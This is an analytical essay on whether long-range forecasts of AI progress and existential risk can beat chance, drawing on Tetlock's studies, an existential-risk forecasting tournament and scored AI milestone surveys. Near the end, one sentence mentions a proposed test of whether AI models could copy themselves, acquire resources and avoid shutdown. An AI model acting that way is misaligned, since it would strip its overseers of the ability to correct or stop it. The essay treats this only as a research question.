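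### Where the five-year rule comes from

*Expert Political Judgment* compared short-term forecasts, which looked one or two years ahead, with long-term ones, which mostly looked three to five years ahead. Muehlhauser gives the scores in a footnote:

| Forecasts | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
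| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Tetlock explains that a calibration score of 0.01 means an average gap of about 10 percentage points, and 0.04 means 20. A discrimination score of 0.01 means the forecasts captured about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and 0.04 means 24%. So the experts' average gap grew from about 15 points to 16, and the share of variation they captured fell from about 16% to 13%. The non-experts lost less discrimination, and their calibration improved slightly. Muehlhauser says these differences are smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

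The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In 2012, Horowitz and Tetlock wrote in *Foreign Policy* that most experts forecasting five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) and the popular blog Farnam Street both quoted the passage. Horowitz and Tetlock's article was about the US National Intelligence Council's reports on world politics 15 to 20 years ahead. They doubted that anyone could do much better than chance that far ahead, but they still wanted the council to state explicit probabilities and score its forecasts for decades, because even small gains in accuracy would be valuable.

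*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Gardner, says there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. It also says that expert accuracy in Tetlock's earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser quotes both statements. Neither says that accuracy had reached chance by year five, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, cites the book for a limit of roughly five years on geopolitical forecasts.

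In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that the 2005 book did not show the futility of forecasting beyond three or five years, and that it "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". They added that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 sentence about chance. The 2023 statement is the better guide to the data, because very few of the forecasts scored in the book extended more than five years ahead.

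### Four meanings of "chance"

A forecaster "at chance" might be doing no better than even odds, the base rate, a prediction of no change, or a non-expert. The 25-year border forecasts beat the first three benchmarks but only tied with non-experts, so they could accurately be described as either at chance or better than chance, depending on the benchmark.

If "chance" means a layperson's accuracy, the experts in the 2005 study had already fallen to it at three to five years. They discriminated no better than the non-experts and were slightly worse calibrated. In EA Global's interview, Tetlock recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman saying that the average expert in the study would struggle to outperform an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, which Tetlock considers more or less accurate. But the non-experts were educated people who followed public affairs and could tell likelier events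 from less likely ones, so experts who only matched them still had some forecasting skill.

The base rate is a harder test. A forecaster beats it on the Brier score only if discrimination exceeds calibration error. Tetlock's explanation suggests that the figures in the table are these two terms of the Brier split described earlier. If so, the experts beat the base rate by 0.004 in the short term and lost to it by 0.005 in the long term, while the non-experts lost by 0.001 and then won by 0.001. All four differences are close to zero, so even the experts had almost no lead to lose after the first two years. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators.

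Random guessing, which the chimp stands for, has no discrimination over many forecasts. The experts' long-term discrimination score of 0.021 was low but not zero, and Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps. The table doesn't show how the experts' forecasts compared with a prediction of no change.

These distinctions matter even more for AGI, because each meaning of "chance" implies a different forecast. Even odds would put 50% on arrival by 2036 and 50% on arrival by 2046, which leaves no chance of arrival in the ten years between. "No change" would put 0% on arrival by any date. The layperson's answer would come from an opinion poll, and there is no agreed base rate. Anyone who proposes assuming chance therefore needs to say which of these forecasts should replace the expert's.

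### Arguments that skill must disappear

The sceptics' main argument is that small differences grow. Tetlock and colleagues cite Taleb and Blyth (2013) among those who conclude from this that long-range forecasting is impossible. Weather is the standard example. If the error in a weather model doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast will last about 20 days. Measuring today's weather ten times more precisely would add less than a week.

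If history works the same way, better information about the present improves forecasts very little. Gardner and Tetlock made a similar point in an essay for the Cato Institute, using the earthquake in Japan as an example. Scientists no longer expect, as they once did, that a better understanding of geology will let them predict such disasters.

Chaos of this kind prevents accurate forecasts of exact details, but it can leave averages and rates predictable. Meteorologists can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though they can't say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Geologists can't name the day of an earthquake, but they can estimate how often earthquakes strike a region. It is hard to know in advance whether an AI timeline is more like a forecast of an exact detail or of an average or rate, and the argument from chaos does not settle this.

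A related argument is that uncertainty compounds at every turning point. A simple example has two possible states and a fixed chance each year of switching between them. A forecaster who knows only the present state and the chance of a switch predicts whichever state is more likely. The table shows how often that forecaster will be right.

| Chance of a switch each year | Right about 5 years ahead | Right about 20 years ahead |
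|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 56% |
| 1% | 95% | 83% |

Accuracy falls towards chance in every row, so the sceptics are right that it declines, but how fast it declines depends entirely on how often the situation changes. A five-year limit would be about right for the top row and far too pessimistic for the bottom one.

Rare shocks could also reduce accuracy, but in a simple example they leave it well above chance after 20 years. Suppose a forecaster would be right 80% of the time in a normal world, but each year brings a 3% chance of a shock that turns the outcome into a coin toss. There is a 54% chance of no shock in 20 years, so the forecaster would be right about 66% of the time. For accuracy to fall to 51%, the chance of a shock would have to be about 16% a year, too high for shocks to count as rare.

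Shocks are a stronger objection when a few events cause most of the damage, because a forecaster can be right about a hundred ordinary questions and miss the one catastrophe that mattered. In 2022, Taleb and others accused superforecasting research of claiming to assess extreme risks through "sports-like tournaments". In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reject that description and argue that improving probability estimates is compatible with raising awareness of systemic risk.

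The sceptics are right that a calm period proves little. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the true risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for those 25 years.

Long-range forecasters also get almost no feedback. Someone who makes 20-year forecasts at age 30 will see the results at 50, with time for perhaps one more round. Tetlock and colleagues accept that experts need feedback to turn their knowledge into accurate probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Missing feedback explains why people might fail to improve, but it does not show that they begin with no skill. The proliferation specialists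 did well at 25 years without ever having seen the results of earlier 25-year forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues cite Kay and King (2020) for a different worry, that forecasting research falsely reassures people that the unknowable is knowable. This worry is more about the harm from relying on a bad forecast than about how accurate forecasts are. A government that commits to one date for AGI could suffer badly even if the forecast was somewhat better than chance.

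### Arguments that some skill survives

Some things change slowly enough to be predictable over decades. Tetlock and colleagues suggest countries' rankings on GDP, life span and corruption as examples, in addition to borders and nuclear status. They compare the forecaster to a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, soil, foundations and storms.

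This is convincing for questions like those in the bottom row of the table above. It is less useful for a technology that nobody has built. The engineer has seen many houses slide, but no one has observed such a technology long enough to know which row it belongs in.

Another argument, based on stabilising feedback, is that big changes in one direction provoke reactions against them, so forecasts of long, radical departures from the status quo are usually a bad bet. Collins, in *Why prediction is pointless*, describes observers who expected the steep oil price rises of the late 1970s to bring prices back down by provoking conservation, exploration and a search for other fuels. Collins also describes an opposing school, which sees history as a series of chaotic shocks passing through networks too intricate to follow.

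Stabilising feedback makes the world more predictable without necessarily making forecasters more skilful. Someone who always predicts a return to normal will do well without knowing anything about oil. Feedback can also amplify change. Sarma and colleagues regard the use of AI to speed up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. If this feedback became strong, habitually predicting the status quo could make AI forecasts worse.

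Technological trends seem to offer better evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites Moore's law as evidence against the supposed five-year limit. This regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip was a strong guide to progress in semiconductors for nearly 50 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular.

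A trend could be predictable even if the individual results behind it are not. Suppose 100 independent research projects each have a 10% chance of success in a given year. Nobody can say which will succeed, but the total will usually fall between about 4 and 16. Any one surprise matters less to a trend that depends on more separate contributions.

Moore's law is famous for having lasted, though, so using it as the example can make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. A fair test would pick a set of trends at the start, without knowing which would continue, and score the extrapolations later. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, say that trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics. But a correct forecast of computing power in 2046 gives a date for AGI only if we also assume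 how much computing power AGI needs. In the EA Global interview, Tetlock is optimistic only about long-range questions with a very strong scientific base, such as climate change and, to some degree, population. Even for population, he finds the spread of estimates surprisingly wide.

Tetlock and colleagues also offer a more abstract argument against ignoring track records. Giving good forecasters zero weight, they argue, implies certainty that some abrupt break has made the past completely uninformative. Since nobody can be certain of that, the weight should be above zero.

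The conclusion is reasonable but limited, because skill can fade to almost nothing without any sudden drop. This happens in the top row of the table above, where the forecaster's edge over a coin toss is about 0.002 percentage points at 20 years. A sceptic can grant that the right weight isn't exactly zero and still treat it as zero in practice. Showing that the weight is large enough to matter requires evidence about the type of question being asked.

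### Calibrated without discriminating

Even if forecasters lose all ability to tell which distant events are more likely to happen, their probabilities can still be useful. If 30 of 200 long-range questions eventually resolve "yes", a forecaster who gives 15% for every question has an AUC of 0.5 and a discrimination score of zero, but perfect calibration.

Suppose each event would cost a planner $10 million, and protection against it costs $1 million. At a 15% probability, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so protection is worth buying in every case. The planner doesn't know which 30 events will happen, but can still make a better decision than someone who trusts a confident forecast of 5%.

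Perfect calibration can also be trivial, as in Muehlhauser's example of a person who puts 50% on heads before each toss of a fair coin. At long range, the right frequency is hard to know. If the forecaster used the 15% from the past and events of this kind then became twice as common, the forecasts would be 15 percentage points too low and the calibration error would be 0.0225, about as bad as the experts' calibration in 2005. So anyone who says that calibration will hold when discrimination fails is assuming that base rates will stay fairly stable, or that forecasters will see them changing.

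### Why chance does not mean late AI

The claim that AI is more than 20 years away is itself a forecast about AI 20 years ahead, though people sometimes infer it from the claim that nobody can make such forecasts. Someone who thinks these forecasts are worthless should discard this one too and use a prior, meaning the probability they would give without any expert's help.

Suppose the prior is a 2% chance of AGI arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already. The chance within 20 years is then 1 − 0.98^20, or 33.2%. Suppose also that a forecaster with a good short-range record says 80%. A reader who gives the forecaster no weight stays at 33.2%, while one who gives some weight ends up between 33.2% and 80%.

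One way to combine the two figures is to average their log-odds. An event's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, name weighted averaging of log-odds as a method for pooling people's forecasts in tournaments. Here it pools a forecast with a prior. The log-odds are −0.70 for the 33.2% prior and 1.39 for the 80% forecast. With equal weights the average is 0.34, which converts back to 58.5%. If the forecast gets only a quarter of the weight, the combined probability is 45.6%.

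These numbers are illustrative, and the prior is invented. Changing it shows how much depends on it:

| Prior chance each year | No weight on the 80% forecast | Quarter weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 20.7% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 33.2% | 45.6% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 64.2% | 68.6% | 72.8% |

With a 2% prior, giving the forecast equal weight instead of no weight changes the answer by 25 percentage points, but when the forecast gets no weight, the choice of prior changes the answer by 55 points. Rejecting long-range forecasts therefore makes the prior more important, and two people who both reject them can disagree more than two people who both trust the forecaster.

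Doubts about long-range forecasting also count against confident predictions of late AI as much as against confident predictions of early AI. If the forecaster had said 5% instead of 80%, a reader with the 2% prior would end up at 13.9% by giving the forecast equal weight, and at 33.2% by giving it no weight.

There is no neutral way to choose the prior. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, says that after *n* years without an event, the chance of it occurring in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If we count from 1956, when AI research became a named field, there have been 70 years without AGI, and the chance of it in the next 20 is 22%. If we count from 2012, when deep learning began to dominate the field, there have been 14, and the chance is 57%. Neither calculation uses expert forecasts, and the difference of 35 percentage points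 comes from the choice of starting year.

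## Does short-range skill show whose long-range forecasts to trust?

A reader who gives long-range forecasts some weight still has to decide whose to use. Superforecasters are the obvious candidates, but their records are short-range. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 tournament on existential risk partly to test whether short-range accuracy shows whom to trust about 2050 or 2100. The early results don't show whom to trust, because superforecasters and subject experts have been about equally accurate overall so far, although the experts did better on AI. The most accurate participants also didn't share any particular view of future risks.

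### Which tournament habits still work at twenty years?

Of the habits that make up tournament skill, starting from a base rate probably holds up best over a long horizon. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post about the institute's results, gives natural pandemics as an example. The historical record suggests about a 20% chance of a sufficiently deadly one by 2100. Experts in the tournament said 8% and superforecasters said 4%, and the blogger considers both reasonable because medicine has improved. The two groups also largely agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes, where forecasters have little to base a rate on.

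Combining forecasts should also keep helping at long range, and in Tetlock's data it helped most at 25 years. But it removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose each forecaster's probability has a shared error of 10 percentage points plus a personal error of typically 20 points. The average squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Averaging 100 such forecasts cuts it to about 0.01, and adding more barely helps. If a whole group misjudges the pace of AI, its median forecast will be wrong too.

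Fine-grained probabilities are less useful at long range. If a forecaster believes *p* but reports *q*, their expected Brier score worsens by (*q* − *p*)², so rounding 63% to 60% worsens it by only 0.0009. Even that small loss assumes that 63% was closer to the truth than 60%, and nobody has shown such precision in twenty-year forecasts.

People may not be able to reliably express the difference between a 0.4% and a 3% chance of a rare catastrophe, even though that difference matters a great deal. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but guessed that it was smaller among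 tournament participants.

Following the news is the forecasting habit that helps least with long-range questions. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes superforecasters as people who change their minds when the facts change. Updating improves accuracy as a tournament question nears its close, but someone who needs a probability for 2046 today gets only the opening forecast. Yearly revisions would be useful, but a better forecast in 2040 doesn't help with a decision in 2026.

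### Why good forecasters may be a poor fit for AI

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-range questions. Besides the lack of feedback, he worries that short-range practice teaches the wrong lessons. The rule "Things will change more slowly than you think" works well over a few months but may work badly over twenty years. Forecasters may find such a rule hard to drop because they can see that an intuition works without knowing where it came from. Sempere also thinks they learned to forecast in a period of comparative technological stagnation.

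His example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years to happen on average, and until it does, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. There is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years, so anyone who picks the forecaster with the better record after ten years will probably pick the one who said 0%.

Sempere says that the 2% forecaster will still have the poorer record when the catastrophe comes. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this is true just before the catastrophe but usually not after it. Each quiet year adds 0.0004 to the 2% forecaster's total, while the catastrophe adds 0.96 to that total and 1 to the other forecaster's. The difference of about 0.04 offsets 99 quiet years. Sempere's underlying point still holds, because the 2% forecaster's record overtakes the other's too late to help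 anyone prepare.

Good forecasters also disagree with each other, so the advice to trust them doesn't produce a single answer. Samotsvety expects more transformative change from AI than the institute's superforecasters did. The questions are also ambiguous. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to Sempere's essay, knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tournament questions are far more clear-cut than real problems, so a good score doesn't show that a person can work out what to ask.

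Another problem is that most forecasting platforms pay little or nothing, so people forecast as a hobby and spend little time on each question. Sempere quotes Dan Luu's review of futurists, in which the relatively accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and had a record of learning from past errors. A generalist who answers dozens of questions in the evenings may learn from past errors without knowing the subjects deeply.

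Even so, Sempere concludes that forecasting "does OK" compared with the alternatives, which include books about the abstract properties of intelligent machines, think-tank reports, online discussion and deference to prominent intellectuals. Most of the objections apply to these sources too. An AI researcher gets no faster feedback on twenty-year predictions than a superforecaster does, and usually has no scored record. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on the dangers of advanced AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models. He thinks abandoning probabilities for scenario planning might be worse still, because it could assume even more about how events will unfold.

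His argument is therefore a reason to be less confident in superforecasters, but not to prefer anyone else. To choose between them and the experts, we need both groups' answers to the same questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. The organisers knew beforehand that the format was not ideal. In March of that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

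The organisers tried to compensate with debate and unusual incentives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other and forecast again. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, for persuasive arguments, and for predicting what other participants would say. The institute counts 172 questions, while earlier descriptions give 59, probably because many questions covered several dates.

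The debate hardly changed anyone's forecasts. The median expert ended up giving a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked more freely for evidence that confirmed their views when embarrassing feedback was further off. Among the participants most worried about AI, long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but short-range ones were not, and these participants overestimated how worried others were. This fits the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if these participants expected the danger to arrive late.

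The "experts" may also not represent expert opinion on AI well. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, saw nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly across the questions, leaving little time for the main disagreements about AI.

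Astral Codex Ten's author found the results hard to dismiss, because the participants were capable and the incentives seemed sound. He lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, still far above the 3% estimated by the tournament's AI experts. He stopped there largely because McCluskey's account of the arguments inside the tournament didn't impress him. A reader who knew less about the arguments would have less reason to stop there, and would depend more on the participants' records.

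### Who was more accurate by mid-2025?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

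Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

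Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that stayed on trend. The period therefore favored the rules, just as quiet years favor the person in Sempere's example who always says 0%. But this also weakens the case for the forecasters. If the rules can match them over two or three years, their advantage at twenty years would have to come from knowing when trends will break, and most of the 38 questions didn't test that.

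AI was the main exception, because progress was much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results. MATH consists of competition-style mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
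| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they were not independent tests. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the ratios are multiplied as though the tests were independent. That is still evidence for the experts on AI, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

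On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so the results don't show that experts are generally better judges of technology. The results are consistent with Sempere's suspicion that superforecasters lean towards predicting slow change.

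In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts of the risks, and they mostly didn't. This could be consistent with their reputation for updating, because the median superforecaster had said that AGI by 2070 would raise the chance of extinction from AI only from 0.38% to 1%. Someone with that view could learn that AGI was much closer and still have little reason to worry about extinction.

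### Why the correlation was close to zero

The institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with any particular view of the risks by 2100. In its summary, it reports that the correlations were all "close to zero" and that none was statistically significant, but it doesn't give the coefficients or their intervals. It concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose assessments of long-term risk are most credible.

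A weak correlation is what we should expect from a noisy score, even if the underlying relationship is fairly strong. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation between people that comes from lasting differences in skill and not from luck. If one question has reliability *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of *n* independent questions:

R = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by √R. Suppose that *r* is 0.02 and that the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.30. Both numbers are invented. With 169 participants, the results would be:

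| Independent questions | Reliability of the score | Expected correlation | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 36% |
| 38 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 74% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 94% |

The tournament probably belongs somewhere between the top two rows. The AI questions were correlated, and a question does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when nearly everyone correctly rates the event as unlikely. The participants were also all well ahead of the public, so there was less difference in skill to detect. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found a similar limit in ordinary tournaments. Psychological traits helped predict a person's later accuracy while their record was short, and the record became the stronger predictor only as it grew.

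Even with perfectly reliable accuracy scores, the institute could have missed skill that carries over to long-range forecasts, because it compared accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Suppose the right probability of some disaster is 5%. Two skilled forecasters both say 5%, and two unskilled ones say 1% and 9%. The average belief is 5% in each pair, so the correlation between skill and belief is zero, even though skill has carried over perfectly.

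A strong correlation could mislead in the same way. If the most accurate participants had all given low risk estimates, they might have had some insight into the long run, or they might just have tended to expect nothing to happen, which makes forecasts more accurate in a quiet period.

Agreement among forecasters is no better as a test. Specialists and generalists agreed closely in 1997 about the chance of nuclear war within a century, but both could be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. They evidently understood what other participants believed, but that doesn't mean they understood what will happen.

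Waiting for the extinction questions to resolve will hardly help show whose forecasts to trust. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will favour a 0.38% forecast of extinction over a 3% forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

### What the questions due in 2030 can add

The next large group of questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure how accuracy on the 2024, 2030 and 2050 questions is correlated, which would compare early accuracy with later accuracy instead of with beliefs. If the people who did best on the early questions also do best in 2030, that will be a reason to give their 2050 forecasts more weight. If the ranking has largely changed, it will be hard to argue that short-range records show whose twenty-year forecasts to trust. Noise alone would change the ranking somewhat, so the institute would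 need to account for it before attributing the change to the longer horizon.

The 2030 questions cover subjects the groups disagree about, including AGI. Superforecasters give a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts give 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover US spending on computer research, the share of people in the labour force in rich countries, and software's share of the US economy. The answers could show whether AI is changing the economy as well as passing tests. The groups agree on some questions, and both expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, for example. The answers to such questions may show which individuals forecast better, but not which group does.

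Better evidence about who forecasts AI progress well may not settle who is right about its dangers. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a follow-up project with 22 people at the extremes of the debate. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to the best question they found would, on average, close the gap by about one percentage point.

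One candidate was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement is about when the danger will arrive, and most of the dates in dispute fall well after 2030.

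## How have forecasts about AI held up so far?

Both sides of the argument about AI timelines cite the record of past forecasts. According to Hadshar, participants in the 2022 tournament who doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon said that forecasts of it had a poor record, while those who expected it sooner said that recent progress had been faster than forecast. There is some evidence for each view, since all the public predictions of human-level AI that had come due by 2012 were too early, but many recent forecasts of particular abilities have been too cautious. Hardly any of the scored forecasts both stated a probability and looked more than ten years ahead.

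### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the subject seem important but late enough that the predictor runs little risk of being proved wrong during their career. Another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

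Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and at least four other well-known figures appeared in both groups.

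When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups are small, and the figures show that they disagreed but not which was more accurate.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Human-level AI did not exist yet, so the only predictions that could be scored by then were wrong ones. Someone who said in 2012 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it for 2027 to 2037, which we can't score yet.

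The sample also favours people who made bold public claims. A survey by Donald Michie in the 1970s suggests that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but the database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction. Muehlhauser (2016) asked in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* whether forecasters today should correct for patterns in earlier predictions. Correcting for the fifteen failures would push today's forecast dates later, but Michie's survey gives no reason to do so.

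### The 2016 survey, ten years on

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports when machine learning researchers expected 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, to become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year. Some researchers gave the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

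*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) scored the second set of answers after about five and a half years. Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19, though a second version of the post gives 0.21. If they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, the score would have been 0.26 or worse. Asterisk's essay on the same forecasts, *Through a Glass Darkly*, called them "just right".

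That seems fair for the total, but the score is not much better than a constant forecast would have earned. Since 10 of the 32 tasks were feasible, a forecast of 31% for every task would have scored 0.215. The researchers did 12% better than that, or 2% better if we use the other version of their score. Nobody in 2016 knew the base rate, though, and Levermore thinks his method penalised the researchers unfairly, because he rounded their probabilities down instead of estimating them at five and a half years. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. Text and code advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

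The period covered by the ten-year probabilities ended in mid-2026, and nobody seems to have published scores for them. The table below is a partial check using five forecasts with fairly clear outcomes. The third column shows when the researchers who gave dates thought the chance would reach 50%.

| Milestone | Chance by 2026 | 50% date | Feasible by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write readable code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting a list | 50% | 2026 | Yes |
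| Translate popular languages about as well as a bilingual amateur | 50% | 2023 | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 25% | 2023 | Yes |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 5% | 2051 | Yes |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1% | 2056 | No |

Ordinary chatbots now do the first three. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, while the best human entrant scored 90.

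Whether the researchers were too cautious depends partly on whether they were asked for a probability or a date. Those who gave a probability put only a 25% chance on AI writing the history essay by 2026, which looks too low. Those who gave a date chose 2023 as the year the chance would reach 50%, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Across the survey's 32 tasks, the ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 feasible tasks, while the dates imply at least 17. Levermore had already counted 10 by early 2023, so 13 was probably too low, but the higher total may not have been.

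The table probably makes the researchers look more cautious than they were, because it is easier to establish that AI has reached a milestone than that it hasn't. For example, they put 90% on AI beating the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within ten years. No lab seems to have shown this publicly, but the survey counts a milestone as met if a lab could reach it in a year if it tried, so the lack of a public demonstration doesn't establish a failure.

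Low-probability forecasts for the most ambitious milestones have held up. In a 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, listed in *Timeline of AI timelines*, none of 80 prominent AI researchers expected superintelligence within ten years. As with the extinction questions, though, the fact that an event has not happened is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

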